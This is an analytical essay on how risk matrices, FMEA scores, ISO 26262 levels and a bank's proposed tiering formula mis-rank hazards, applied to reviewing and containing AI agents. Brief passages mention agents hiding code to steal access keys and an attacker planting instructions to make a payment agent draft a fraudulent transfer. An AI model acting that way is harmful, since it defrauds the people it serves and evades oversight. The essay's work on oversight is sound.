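| Severity | Frequent | Probable | Occasional | Remote | Improbable |
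|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Marginal | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Critical | High | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Catastrophic | High | High | High | High | Medium |

Many matrices use red, yellow and green instead of words. According to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, green means acceptable, yellow means "monitor, reduce if possible", and red means someone has to reduce the risk. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes the matrix as a screening tool for deciding which issues to treat first and which to set aside for now.

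The designer chooses the colours before anyone rates a hazard. They are supposed to follow an underlying quantity:

risk = frequency × severity

Frequency times severity is the expected-harm formula with its first two terms combined. For an agent, frequency is the chance of a harmful action times the share of harmful actions that the reviewer misses, and severity is the loss when one gets through.

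### What the colour leaves out

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined how well the colours follow that quantity. One of Cox's criticisms is that typical matrices have poor resolution and can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

Suppose risk is frequency times severity, both run from 0 to 1, and a two-by-two matrix splits each scale at 0.5. A hazard is Low if both ratings are low, High if both are high, and Medium otherwise. High hazards have a risk of at least 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) and Low hazards have at most 0.25, so the matrix ranks them correctly against each other. But Medium hazards range from almost 0 to 0.5, which overlaps with both. If hazards are spread evenly over the square, only 12.5% of random pairs contain one High and one Low (2 × ¼ × ¼). In every other pair, the categories are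 the same or could put the hazards in the wrong order.

Adding more cells helps only partly, because a curve of equal risk slopes downward across the grid and cuts through several straight-edged cells. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains how Cox used this to work out which colourings make sense. If every red hazard has to be riskier than every green one, a red cell cannot share an edge with a green cell. An equal-risk curve through the middle of that edge would leave part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it.

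Cox added two further requirements, that colours pass through an intermediate colour and that equal risks be treated alike, and showed that three-by-three and four-by-four matrices with three colours each have only one acceptable colouring. The four-by-four version has four red cells and seven green ones. If risks are spread evenly across the matrix, about 22% of random pairs have one risk in red and the other in green, and only those pairs are certain to be in the right order. Many published matrices fail these requirements. In a review of oil-industry papers that JPT summarises, most matrices had inconsistent colours, including some red cells that were less risky than yellow ones.

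Cox also criticises range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating. On the two-by-two matrix, a hazard scored 0.01 on both axes and one scored 0.49 on both are rated Low, although the second has about 2,400 times the risk.

The inputs can also be ambiguous, because the same event may end in many ways but the user has to choose one severity. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, gives the example of someone slipping on a wet kitchen floor, who will usually get a bruise but could die. Talbot advises rating the worst credible outcome, but reviewers still have to agree on what is credible. An agent's deletion of a database is similarly hard to rate, since Lemkin recovered his data by rolling back while PocketOS had a 30-hour outage.

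Even a rating based on counting events can be unclear. Krisper points out that a car-safety standard has one class for situations that happen "a few times a year" and another for those that happen monthly or more often. A situation that happens eight times a year could go in either class. A one-step change in a borderline score can halve the development effort the standard requires, which gives a team a reason to argue for the lower class.

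### Two leaks

Cox gives an example of a reversed ranking, which Krisper works through on the military matrix. It compares a fuel leak that spills an ounce five times an hour with one that spills 10 pounds once a week.

| Leak | Frequency rating | Severity rating | Level | Fuel lost per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ounce, five times an hour | Frequent | Negligible | Medium | 52.5 pounds |
| 10 pounds, once a week | Frequent | Marginal or critical | High | 10 pounds |

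The small leak happens 840 times a week (5 × 24 × 7) and loses 840 ounces of fuel, or 52.5 pounds. That is more than five times as much as the large leak loses, but the small leak gets the lower level. Both leaks arguably belong in the top frequency class, so the matrix separates them only by the size of each spill, despite an 840-fold difference in how often they happen.

The reversal also depends on what counts as one hazard. An engineer who recorded the small leak as "52.5 pounds a week" would probably give it a higher severity, and the reversal would disappear. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods that AI developers could borrow from other industries, describes the converse effect, in which dividing a risk more finely produces more entries, each with lower ratings. Total weight may not be the right measure of damage either, since 10 pounds of fuel at once may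 do harm that a slow drip does not.

Permission rules that apply to each action separately can produce the same error. For example, one customer-service agent might issue 840 mistaken refunds of $3 each in a week, while another issues a single mistaken refund of $500. A rule that requires approval for refunds above $100 would hold the $500 refund for review but let the first agent lose $2,520. A weekly spending cap would limit the repeated loss because it applies to the total.

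### When every Low hazard is worse than every Medium one

A matrix can do worse than an occasional reversal. Return to the two-by-two matrix, and suppose that more severe hazards are less frequent in a regular way:

frequency = 0.75 − severity

The risk of each hazard is then severity × (0.75 − severity). The hazards fall into three ranges of severity, from 0 to 0.75.

| Severity | Frequency | Level | Risk |
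|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Medium | Below 0.125 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.25 | Low | 0.125 to about 0.141 |
| Above 0.5 | Below 0.25 | Medium | Below 0.125 |

Risk peaks in the middle, where severity and frequency are both 0.375 and their product is about 0.141. The product falls below 0.125 at either end, where one factor is large but the other is very small. The matrix labels the ends Medium because one rating is high, and the middle Low because neither is. Except at the boundary, every Medium hazard is therefore less risky than every Low one.

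Someone who treated the Medium hazards first would always choose wrongly between a Medium and a Low. If severities are spread evenly, two-thirds of the hazards are Medium and one-third Low, so 4/9 of random pairs contain one of each, and the matrix puts all of those in the wrong order. If coin tosses decide the pairs with the same rating, only about 28% of all pairs end up in the right order, compared with 50% if coin tosses decided every pair. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in this case.

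A negative correlation between frequency and severity is not enough to produce this result. The correlation is perfectly negative in each of the following cases, but only one reverses the order.

| Frequency + severity | Level in the middle | Level at the ends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Low | Medium | Every comparison between levels is wrong |
| 1 | Medium | Medium | The matrix ranks nothing |
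| 1.25 | High | Medium | Every comparison between levels is right |

The riskiest hazards are in the middle each time, but the middle can fall below or above the cut-offs. The reversal therefore depends on where the designer sets them as well as on the correlation.

### The blood-transfusion test

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the problem in real data. They chose infections spread through donated blood because they expected the worst ones to be the rarest. They argue that negative correlations between severity and frequency are common because risk managers work hardest to prevent severe harm.

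They used Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996 for twelve infections or types of contamination. For most of these, they measured frequency as the share of blood donors affected. They judged severity on a scale from 10 to 100,000, based on factors such as deaths, complications and available treatment. More frequent hazards tended to be less severe, with a correlation of −0.81.

The matrix grouped risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range, into the same Low category. But Vatanpour and colleagues found no reversals between Low and Medium in the original data. For instance, Epstein-Barr virus was rated Medium with a risk of 90 (0.9 × 100), and TT virus was rated Low with a risk of 3 (0.3 × 10).

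The researchers had few Medium hazards to compare and none rated higher, probably because blood services had already reduced the worst risks. So they fitted a curve to the data and generated four hypothetical hazards in the gap. Two of these were rated Medium, with risks of 0.21 and 0.50. TT virus was rated Low, even though its risk was higher, at 10 on the curve and 3 in the original data. The reversal Cox predicted appeared only after the researchers added the hypothetical hazards.

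Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that "the practical scope of the problem was limited" and advised against abandoning matrices. Their test covered twelve infections, with severities assigned by judgment, so it cannot establish how often rankings are reversed elsewhere. It shows that even a strong negative correlation may leave the ranking intact.

### The case for keeping matrices

Talbot, who helped build a software platform for risk assessment, accepts Cox's criticisms but thinks they don't account for the purpose of matrices, which is to give a workshop a shared structure and a rough list of priorities. In Talbot's view, any risk in the top ten needs attention, and whether it ranks third or fourth hardly matters. Managers should then choose what to do by considering costs and available controls. In Talbot's kitchen example, the leak that causes the wet floor is a fairly low risk, but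 it is so cheap to fix that someone should call a plumber anyway.

This is a good answer to poor resolution but a weaker one to reversals, because a serious hazard could be missing from the top ten. Talbot says that most of the flaws arise only when people use a matrix in isolation, but screening is meant to spare people a closer look at the Low items, so the defence depends on someone checking them anyway. Talbot also says that adding the two ratings would give the same priorities as multiplying them, which is not always true. Ratings of 1 and 5 rank above ratings of 2 and 3 when added (6 against 5), but below them when multiplied (5 against 6).

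*Risk assessment at AGI companies* lists several of the same limitations but still "strongly" recommends matrices to AI developers, partly because they are easy to use and allow comparisons between different types of risk. Krisper would replace them with estimated ranges and simulations of possible losses. This approach avoids many of the errors, but the estimates may be little more than guesses when a company has just started using an agent.

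A less drastic fix is to make each step on the scales a fixed multiple of the last. Levine (2012) argues in *Improving risk matrices* that such logarithmic scales better distinguish hazards of very different sizes. If each step is tenfold, users can add the step numbers, because moving up one step always multiplies risk by about ten. The small fuel leak would be in the third frequency band (100 to 1,000 times a week) and the first size band (1 to 10 ounces). The large one would be in the first frequency band and the third size band. Each would total 4, so they would rank equally, which is still imprecise but better than ranking them in the wrong order.

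People may find such scales hard to read. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two online experiments with 2,699 people in total. Comprehension improved when the labels showed the real growth (1, 5, 25, 125, 625) instead of 1 to 5, but matrices were not always better than a short paragraph of text. The Winton Centre at Cambridge reports in a summary of the work that people using a standard matrix got only 7 of 18 risk comparisons right. These were members of the public, and trained risk managers might do better.

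### Do operators contain what they do not review?

A risk matrix for agents can use lack of oversight in place of frequency and blast radius in place of severity. Careful operators might review powerful agents closely and tightly contain the ones they leave unsupervised. The two factors would then be negatively correlated, which could produce the case where, according to Cox, a risk matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

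In this invented example, each agent attempts a harmful action in 1% of its tasks. A two-by-two matrix has one scale for the share of harmful actions missed, divided at 50%, and another for the possible loss, divided at $50,000.

| Agent | Harmful actions the reviewer misses | Loss if one gets through | Level | Expected harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely reviewed, loosely contained | 10% | $65,000 | Medium | $65 |
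| Partly reviewed, partly contained | 35% | $40,000 | Low | $140 |
| Barely reviewed, tightly contained | 65% | $10,000 | Medium | $65 |

The agent in the middle causes more than twice as much expected harm as either of the others but gets the lowest level. It might be a coding agent whose user reads some of its requests and whose sandbox allows some network access. Neither control looks alarming by itself, so a reviewer looking for extremes would miss the agent.

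Ranking each agent by its worse factor, as the TrustX framework does, would also put the middle agent last. A firm that could not survive a $65,000 loss may sensibly give the loosely contained agent priority even though its expected harm is lower, but it should make that choice knowingly.

Anthropic's study of agents' tool calls is the best available source for checking whether the two factors are negatively correlated in practice. Its risk score measures how bad the consequences would be if something went wrong, which is close to blast radius. Its autonomy score is a looser proxy for missing oversight, because it measures whether the agent acts independently or follows explicit instructions, not whether anyone approves its actions.

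Anthropic's post plots the risk and autonomy scores but gives no correlation between them. The corner with high risk and high autonomy is "sparsely populated but not empty". This could be because operators limit the damage that unreviewed actions can do, or because risky actions are rare. If 2% of calls were risky and 30% were highly autonomous, and the two were unrelated, only 0.6% would be in that corner.

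The post also lists average scores for ten groups of calls, but these are too few and too selective to show how risk and autonomy are related in agents generally. The correlation across the groups is about −0.47. Anthropic chose them because they were high on risk or autonomy, which leaves out the many calls that were low on both and pushes the correlation downward. The result also depends heavily on one group, in which agents hid code for stealing access keys inside ordinary software features. That group scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, and without it the correlation is −0.86.

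The study's figures on safeguards do not settle the question either. Anthropic estimates that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and that 73% had some human involvement. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that 27% of calls had no human involved, and that between 7% and 27% of all calls had a safeguard but no human. So anywhere from about a quarter to all of the calls without a human had a safeguard. Claude also tended to see human involvement where there was none, so even this range is uncertain.

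Other findings give some reason to doubt that containment replaces review. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks, which included searching for unknown security flaws. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons: approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come from more experienced users. In Claude Code, new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to have moved from approving actions to watching them, so they may catch a mistake too late. Anthropic does not report whether they also tightened containment, and the survey by Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers do this to compensate.

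Agents' reach has also been growing. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, classified 177,436 publicly available agent tools for the UK AI Security Institute. Tools that change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026, as estimated from downloads. Stein did not measure oversight, so the study cannot show whether agents with more reach got less review. Most of these tools supported medium-stakes work, so agents that could do moderate damage may be common.

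The evidence does not establish that agents in general fit Cox's bad case, but a particular organisation's agents might. An organisation that followed Safin and Balta's advice to give less reach to agents with less review would create the negative correlation itself. If its controls were also fairly strong overall, most of its agents could fall below the cut-offs in the middle, as in the example. Vatanpour and colleagues recommend considering the likely correlation before relying on a matrix. A company with twenty agents could also roughly estimate each agent's miss rate and loss, multiply the two, and compare the products with the matrix's colours.

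### Permission levels without a ranking

The comparison with risk matrices has limits because people do not always use permission levels to rank risks. When a developer switches Claude Code from Manual to auto mode, the setting determines who checks the next command. Nobody has to decide whether this session is riskier than another, so there is no ranking to reverse. The setting may still be a bad choice for other reasons, such as a reviewer who misses too much.

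A matrix also rates hazards by their existing frequency and severity, whereas an operator can change how an agent is reviewed and contained. If the agent in the middle of the example looks too risky, the operator can close its network access. The two factors also leave out how likely the agent is to attempt something harmful. The example held this at 1% for every agent, but an agent that reads email from strangers may face far more attempts to mislead it than one that reads a company's own price list.

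Ladders on which oversight falls as possible damage rises are less prone to reversals than the matrix in Cox's example. If missing oversight and blast radius always had the same value on their scales, risk would be that value squared, and a higher level would always mean more risk. ExxonMobil's ladder is close to this pattern, so it would rank agents well in an organisation whose agents all fit the pattern. It is less reliable for agents that don't, such as the legislation monitor and the records tool.

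Ranking errors matter once someone uses the tiers to set priorities. An audit team might inspect only the agents in the top two tiers, or a manager might assign reviewers by tier. The agent with the highest expected harm could then go uninspected because its tier was low.

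## Scores that combine severity with human control

A standard risk matrix has no separate rating for the chance that someone catches a failure before it does harm. Some engineering schemes add this rating and combine it with severity and frequency into a single number or level. In 2026, two researchers proposed a similar score for AI agents in banks. It combines an agent's possible impact with its autonomy and its tools.

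### Severity, occurrence and detection

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways a product or process could fail and decide which to fix first. Traditionally, they rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect in time. They multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. A detection rating of 1 means tests or inspections will almost certainly catch the problem, and 10 means they will almost certainly miss it. The detection rating therefore corresponds to an agent reviewer's catch rate, but on a reversed scale.

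| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could kill someone, but is rare and easy to catch | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Annoys the driver, and is more common and harder to catch | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |

The annoyance gets the higher priority. Whether that order is right depends on what the ratings stand for. Suppose, with invented figures, that a death counts as a loss of $10 million and the annoyance as $1,000. The deadly failure affects one car in a million and inspectors miss 5% of cases, while the annoyance affects one car in 10,000 and they miss 20%. The expected harm per car is 50 cents for the deadly failure and 2 cents for the annoyance. If the deadly failure affected only one car in a billion, its expected harm would fall to a twentieth of a cent and the order would reverse, yet an engineer might rate its frequency as 2 in both cases.

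Wheeler (2011) explains in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* that multiplication needs a ratio scale, which has equal steps and a true zero, as money and percentages do. Temperatures in Fahrenheit have equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so 80 degrees is not twice as hot as 40. FMEA ratings have neither property. Wheeler also found that the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different scores. Fifteen combinations share the score 360. One describes a dangerous fault that engineers have a fairly good chance of catching before production, and another describes a flaw in fit and finish that they cannot catch at the design stage. Each affects about a third of vehicles.

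Krisper objects that better detection greatly reduces the number without making the hazard less severe. But detection also reduces how often the failure reaches a customer, so it belongs in an estimate of expected harm. The number's real weakness is that someone who sees only the 40 cannot tell that the failure is deadly or that inspectors are keeping the number low. If the inspections stopped working and the detection rating rose from 2 to 10, the number would rise to 200.

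### A table in place of the product

Car makers in North America and Germany used to require different versions of FMEA, so a supplier to both needed two manuals. In 2019 their industry groups, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook. It replaces the risk priority number with an "action priority", according to AIAG (2019) and VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023). Engineers still give the three ratings, but they look up the combination in a table instead of multiplying. For a High priority, they must either improve the design or process or document why the existing controls are enough. For a Medium priority they should do one of these, and for a Low priority they don't have to do either.

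The table gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) reproduces it in a compact form that allows the two methods to be compared.

| Severity, occurrence, detection | Risk priority number | Action priority |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 2 | 120 | High |
| 2, 6, 10 | 120 | Low |
| 10, 4, 2 | 80 | High |
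| 5, 5, 5 | 125 | Low |
| 10, 2, 2 | 40 | Low |
| 4, 4, 4 | 64 | Low |

A lookup table uses only the order of the ratings, so renumbering the levels would not change any priority. Its designers still had to make trade-offs, but anyone can find the cell for a particular combination and dispute the priority it assigns.

The last two rows are the deadly failure and the annoyance from the earlier example. The table gives them the same priority and no longer ranks the annoyance higher. Detection still affects the priority of the gravest failures. With a severity of 10 and an occurrence of 2, the priority is Low if the detection rating is 4 or less, Medium if it is 5 or 6, and High if it is 7 or more. A possibly fatal failure can therefore need no further action because people expect to catch it. Barsalou points out that the action priority ranks what to work on and does not measure the level of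 risk.

According to Quality Digest (2020), users of the older method also had to pay attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number. That rule would have flagged the deadly failure, which the new table by itself rates Low.

Barsalou simulated 10,000 sets of ratings to see how much work each method would create. The table rated 3,199 of the sets High, while 5,141 had a risk priority number of at least 100, a threshold that some companies use. A company relying on that threshold would have missed 249 of the High cases because their numbers were below 100. The simulation used every rating from 1 to 10 equally often. Ratings for real products are unlikely to be spread so evenly, so the proportions in a real factory could be quite different.

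Wheeler prefers to write the three ratings side by side as a code, with severity first, and sort the codes in descending order. Every combination has its own code that shows all three ratings. But one reader of Wheeler's column asked whether 811 should come before 799. The failure coded 811 is slightly more severe, but it almost never happens and is easy to catch, while the one coded 799 happens all the time and almost always escapes notice. Sorting by severity first assumes that any increase in severity outweighs any difference in the other two ratings, which is a more extreme trade-off than most engineers would choose.

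### How well a driver can avert the harm

Engineers use the car-safety standard ISO 26262 to decide how rigorously to develop a car's electronic systems. They rate each hazard for severity, from S1 for light or moderate injuries to S3 for life-threatening or fatal ones. Exposure, rated from E1 to E4, is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability, rated from C1 to C3, is how well the driver or other people could avoid the harm by reacting in time. At C3, this would be difficult or impossible. The three ratings determine a level from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management.

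For a hazard with the highest severity and exposure, the level depends entirely on controllability:

| Controllability | Level |
|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | B |
| C2, normally controllable | C |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | D |

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes how adding the class numbers gives the same levels as the full table. A total of 10 is a D, 9 a C, 8 a B and 7 an A. Adding makes sense if each class is about the same multiple of the one below it, as on the logarithmic scales that Levine recommends for risk matrices. Krisper describes the three scales as logarithmic, but there is no agreed factor by which a death is worse than a severe injury.

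Six different combinations add up to 8. A frequent hazard that could kill people but that drivers can easily avert is therefore a B, as is a frequent hazard that nobody can avert but that causes at most moderate injuries. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, warns in a study of automated lane-centering systems that a low level does not make a hazard less severe.

Combining the ratings is still reasonable here, because manufacturers use the level to decide how reliable the electronics must be. If drivers can easily correct a fault, the electronics can be somewhat less reliable. The risk is that the manufacturer relies on a driver who is not paying attention. Cars with "Level 2" automation steer and control their own speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA's analysts therefore rated these cars twice, first assuming that the driver was watching and then assuming that the driver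 was not.

| Hazard of the lane-centering system | Driver engaged | Driver not engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Steers too little and leaves the lane | B | D |
| Steers too much and leaves the lane | D | D |
| Switches off unexpectedly | B | D |
| Hands over control badly | B | D |
| Interferes with other systems | B | D |

The car is the same in both columns. The analysts added the second column because of several reports that drivers had misused such systems despite warnings in the manual. One study they cite found that a distracted driver took about 0.7 seconds to steer after an alert, while others suggested that a driver's attention could take 10 seconds to return to the road. A safety case based on the first column could therefore fail even if the electronics stayed the same.

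In a driverless car, there may be nobody to take over. NHTSA rated all fully automated cars C3, partly because some designs have no steering wheel or pedals. A car with a reliable backup system therefore gets the same controllability rating as a car with none.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording two separate kinds of evidence for self-driving cars. "Transferability" is how reliably the car can hand control to a backup that brings it to a safe state in time. "Predictability" is how well pedestrians and other drivers can anticipate what the car will do. A manufacturer that claims a transferability class must specify the fault, the driving conditions and the deadline, and report how often the handover succeeded. The class depends on the lower end of the confidence interval for that success rate, so a handful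 of successful tests would not be enough.

Shinde and colleagues also compare the class claimed for a design with the class that tests support. The two can differ because, for example, a car designed to pull over onto the shoulder cannot do so if the shoulder is blocked. If the tested class is one step worse than the claimed class, the manufacturer has to qualify the claim, test further or restrict where the car drives. If it is two or more steps worse, the claim is invalid for those conditions. The proposal is not part of the standard, and it leaves the success rates for each class to be set later. But the comparison would be useful for agents too, because "a person approves every action" describes a design, and only a test can show how many harmful actions that person stops.

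### A risk score for banks' agents

Banks keep inventories of the models they use, such as those that score loan applications, and test the riskier ones more thoroughly. *Recursive Governance*, by Advaith Nila Narayanan and Sriram Nagaraj, extends this practice to agents. Its score has three inputs:

R = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool score

Impact runs from 1 to 10 and is supposed to measure the most financial or operational harm an agent could do. Autonomy runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. Each tool adds to the tool score, from 0.5 points if it only reads internal data to 5 points if it can do something irreversible such as wiring money. The tool score stops at 20, so R cannot exceed 38. Agents with an R of at least 28.5 are in Tier 1, the riskiest. Those from 15.2 up to 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier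 3.

With the cap and the weights, tools can add at most 8 points to an agent's score, so a long list of harmless tools cannot by itself raise an agent out of Tier 3, the lowest tier. One of the paper's example agents indexes logs and documents with 60 read-only tools, and has an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. If the bank just added up the tool points, they would come to 30 and the agent's total would be 32, close to the scores of trading agents. Under the actual formula, the agent scores 9.2 (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20) and stays in Tier 3.

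The tool score can still push an agent that is close to a cut-off into a higher tier. An agent with an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 3 scores 12.6 before its tools are counted. Thirteen read-only internal tools would add 2.6 points and put it in Tier 2. In the paper's inventory of 17 invented agents, seven of the ten above Tier 3 would be in a lower tier without their tool scores. The higher tier may be appropriate if the tools are dangerous, but the total doesn't show whether they are. Forty read-only tools add the same 20 points as four tools that can each wire money, and a fifth wire-transfer tool would add nothing.

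### Approval and the lowest tier

The formula multiplies impact by autonomy, so the amount of human review limits how high an agent can score. The table below assumes the maximum impact and the maximum tool score at every autonomy level.

| Autonomy | What people do | Highest possible score | Riskiest possible tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve every action | 14 | Tier 3 |
| 2 | Can stop an action before a timeout | 20 | Tier 2 |
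| 3 | Read a summary of the logs each day | 26 | Tier 2 |
| 4 | Handle exceptions only | 32 | Tier 1 |
| 5 | Review no individual actions | 38 | Tier 1 |

An agent that needs approval for every action is always in Tier 3, whatever it can reach. The wire-transfer assistant from the first section would share that tier with a tool that displays server status. An agent that trades all day without asking also stays out of Tier 1 if someone reads its logs once a day. That person may discover a disastrous trade but cannot prevent it.

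The tier determines how thoroughly the bank tests an agent before using it. Tier 1 agents must pass tests with planted malicious instructions and extreme inputs to their tools. For Tier 3 agents, the bank only checks the overall pattern of their outputs. The bank would therefore not run the malicious-instruction tests on the wire-transfer assistant, although an attacker could use such instructions to make it draft a plausible but fraudulent transfer for a busy manager to approve. The bank also checks hourly whether the supplier has changed the model behind a Tier 1 agent, but only weekly for Tier 3.

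The formula also includes an implicit estimate of how well people review an agent's actions. Moving an agent from autonomy 5 to autonomy 1 divides the first part of its score by five, which in the expected-harm formula would be the effect of a reviewer who catches 80% of harmful actions. That 80% comes from numbering the five autonomy levels 1 to 5, not from any measurement of reviewers.

The paper's trade-execution agent has an impact of 10, an autonomy of 5 and a tool score of 13, for a total of 35.2, which puts it in Tier 1. If a person had to approve every trade, the total would drop to 11.2 and the agent would move to Tier 3. If the bank instead reduced the autonomy value in proportion to the catch rate, the 13.6% that Anthropic measured for human reviewers would give a value of 4.32 (5 × 0.864) and a total of 31.1, which is still in Tier 1. The 59.6% in Yan's experiment would give a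 total of about 17.3, which is in Tier 2. Neither study tested bank staff, so these totals are only illustrations, but they show that an agent with a human approver could belong in any of the three tiers.

### Counting oversight twice

The definition of impact makes this worse, because the presence of a person affects the impact rating as well as the autonomy rating. *Recursive Governance* describes an impact of 10 as direct write access to a trading or credit system "with no human-in-the-loop confirmation". An impact of 5 is for an agent that makes recommendations to a human decision-maker. Under a literal reading, an agent whose every action needs approval could not have an impact of 10.

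Suppose the bank adds an approval step to the trade-execution agent and lowers both its autonomy rating, from 5 to 1, and its impact rating, from 10 to 7. The score falls to 9.4, compared with 11.2 if the bank lowers only the autonomy rating. Both scores put the agent in Tier 3.

The double counting causes more trouble when the bank later removes the approval step. An employee who updates only the autonomy rating, the obvious one to change, would get a score of 26.2 (0.6 × 7 × 5 + 0.4 × 13). That would put the agent in Tier 2, although with the same access and the same lack of review it previously scored 35.2 and was in Tier 1. If impact measured only what the agent could do without anyone stopping it, the autonomy rating would be the only one the employee had to update.

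Reach has a similar overlap, because write access to a trading system raises both the impact rating and the tool score. Some overlap may be harmless if the designers choose the weights with it in mind, but it makes the weights hard to interpret, since the 0.6 and the 0.4 do not apply to separate things.

The paper's simulation could not reveal these problems because its inventory has no high-impact agent that a person supervises closely. Every agent with an impact of 6 or more has an autonomy of at least 3, and every agent with an impact of 3 or less has an autonomy of 1 or 2.

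Narayanan and Nagaraj do separate an agent's tier from the decision to suspend it. The tier depends on the agent's score, while suspension depends on whether the agent has failed a test or relies on output from an agent that has. In the simulation, the trade-execution agent failed and the system suspended the six agents that depended on it directly or indirectly, three in Tier 2 and three in Tier 3. The other three Tier 1 agents kept running. If suspension had depended on a high score, the bank would have shut down its most important agents even when nothing was wrong with them.

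### Changing the labels

Even without double counting, the product has a weakness shared by all products of ordinal scores, which is that it depends on how the designers number the levels. For example, a payment agent with an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 2 scores 20, while a refund agent with an impact of 6 and an autonomy of 4 scores 24. Squaring every impact rating keeps the ratings in the same order, but the payment agent then scores higher, with 200 against 144.

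| Agent | Autonomy | Impact | Product | Impact squared | New product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment agent | 2 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 200 |
| Refund agent | 4 | 6 | 24 | 36 | 144 |

The reversal can also change the tiers. Dividing the squares by 10 keeps the top impact rating at 10, so the bank could keep the same cut-offs. If both agents have a tool score of 9, both are in Tier 2 under the original labels. Under the new labels, the payment agent stays in Tier 2, but the refund agent drops to Tier 3.

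Neither set of labels is correct. The paper gives examples only for impacts of 1, 5 and 10, so it is unclear how much worse a 10 is than a 6. If a 10 meant a possible loss of $10 million and a 6 meant $100,000, the original labels would greatly understate the difference. Even if review missed twice as many of the refund agent's harmful actions as the payment agent's, the payment agent's expected harm would be 50 times as high, assuming that both attempt harmful actions equally often.

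If two agents have the same tools, relabelling can reverse their order only when one has greater impact and the other has more autonomy. A bank most needs the score to be right in these cases.

### When combining is sound

The simplest sound method is to multiply measured quantities. Krisper notes that multiplying impact by probability is valid on ratio scales, so a bank could use the expected-harm formula with estimates from its own records. Changing the currency would multiply every result by the same amount and would not change the ranking. A negative correlation between the factors can make a risk matrix worse than chance, but it would not be a problem here because the bank would calculate each agent's product from that agent's figures.

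Expected loss may still not reflect what the bank cares about, since one ruinous loss can be worse than many small ones with the same total. Multi-attribute utility theory, which the decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa helped develop, handles such cases. A utility function gives each outcome a number that reflects someone's preferences, so the best choice has the highest average utility. The theory specifies when several factors can be combined in one function by addition or multiplication.

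Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, uses two conditions. Factors are preferentially independent if the trade-off someone would make between two of them does not depend on the level of the others. A factor is utility independent if the person's choices between gambles on that factor stay the same whatever the levels of the others. With only two factors, it is enough that each is utility independent of the other. If we score both factors from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), the combined badness then has this form:

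badness = k₁a + k₂b + (1 − k₁ − k₂)ab

Here *a* is how bad the person finds the first factor and *b* is how bad they find the second. The constant k₁ is how bad the outcome is when the first factor is at its worst and the second is at its best, and k₂ is how bad it is in the reverse case. If the two constants add up to 1, the last term disappears and the formula is a weighted sum, but otherwise the factors interact.

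For an agent, *a* could represent the possible loss and *b* the share of harmful actions that reviewers miss. The size of the possible loss doesn't matter if reviewers miss nothing, and the quality of review doesn't matter if the possible loss is zero, so both constants are zero and only the product *ab* remains. This limiting case of Keeney's formula matches the expected-harm calculation. A bank that could be fined for unreviewed trades even when they do no damage would need a k₂ above zero.

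The conditions can fail when a manager's attitude to losses depends on the level of review. Suppose a bank's insurance covers losses only from trades that a person approved. A manager might then accept a small risk of a very large loss when someone reviews the trades, but refuse the same risk when nobody does. Neither a weighted sum nor a product would properly represent this manager's attitude to losses.

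Designers can check the conditions before choosing a formula. In *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, Keeney (1974) points out that people can reasonably be expected to say whether the conditions hold, because each involves only trade-offs between two factors or gambles on one. Keeney tried this with a hospital nurse who had to order enough blood to avoid shortages without ordering so much that some expired. The nurse had no scientific training, but Keeney confirmed that the conditions held and built a function that seemed to represent the nurse's preferences fairly well. In an earlier study that Keeney describes, researchers built functions for twenty US Air Force pilots who judged how safe it was to land in different situations. The researchers compared each function's predictions with the pilot's own choices between forty pairs of situations and considered the results satisfactory.

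These methods take time, and Keeney calls putting numbers on preferences the weakest link in applying decision analysis to problems with several goals. He also thinks the formulas can be good approximations when the conditions hold only roughly, which leaves some room for simpler scores. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis*, a blog post based largely on the work of the risk analyst Douglas Hubbard, criticises scores for assuming, without testing, that their factors are independent. It also cites Hubbard's finding that about three-quarters of answers on a five-point scale are a 3 or a 4, so a small change of opinion can move an item a long way in the ranking.

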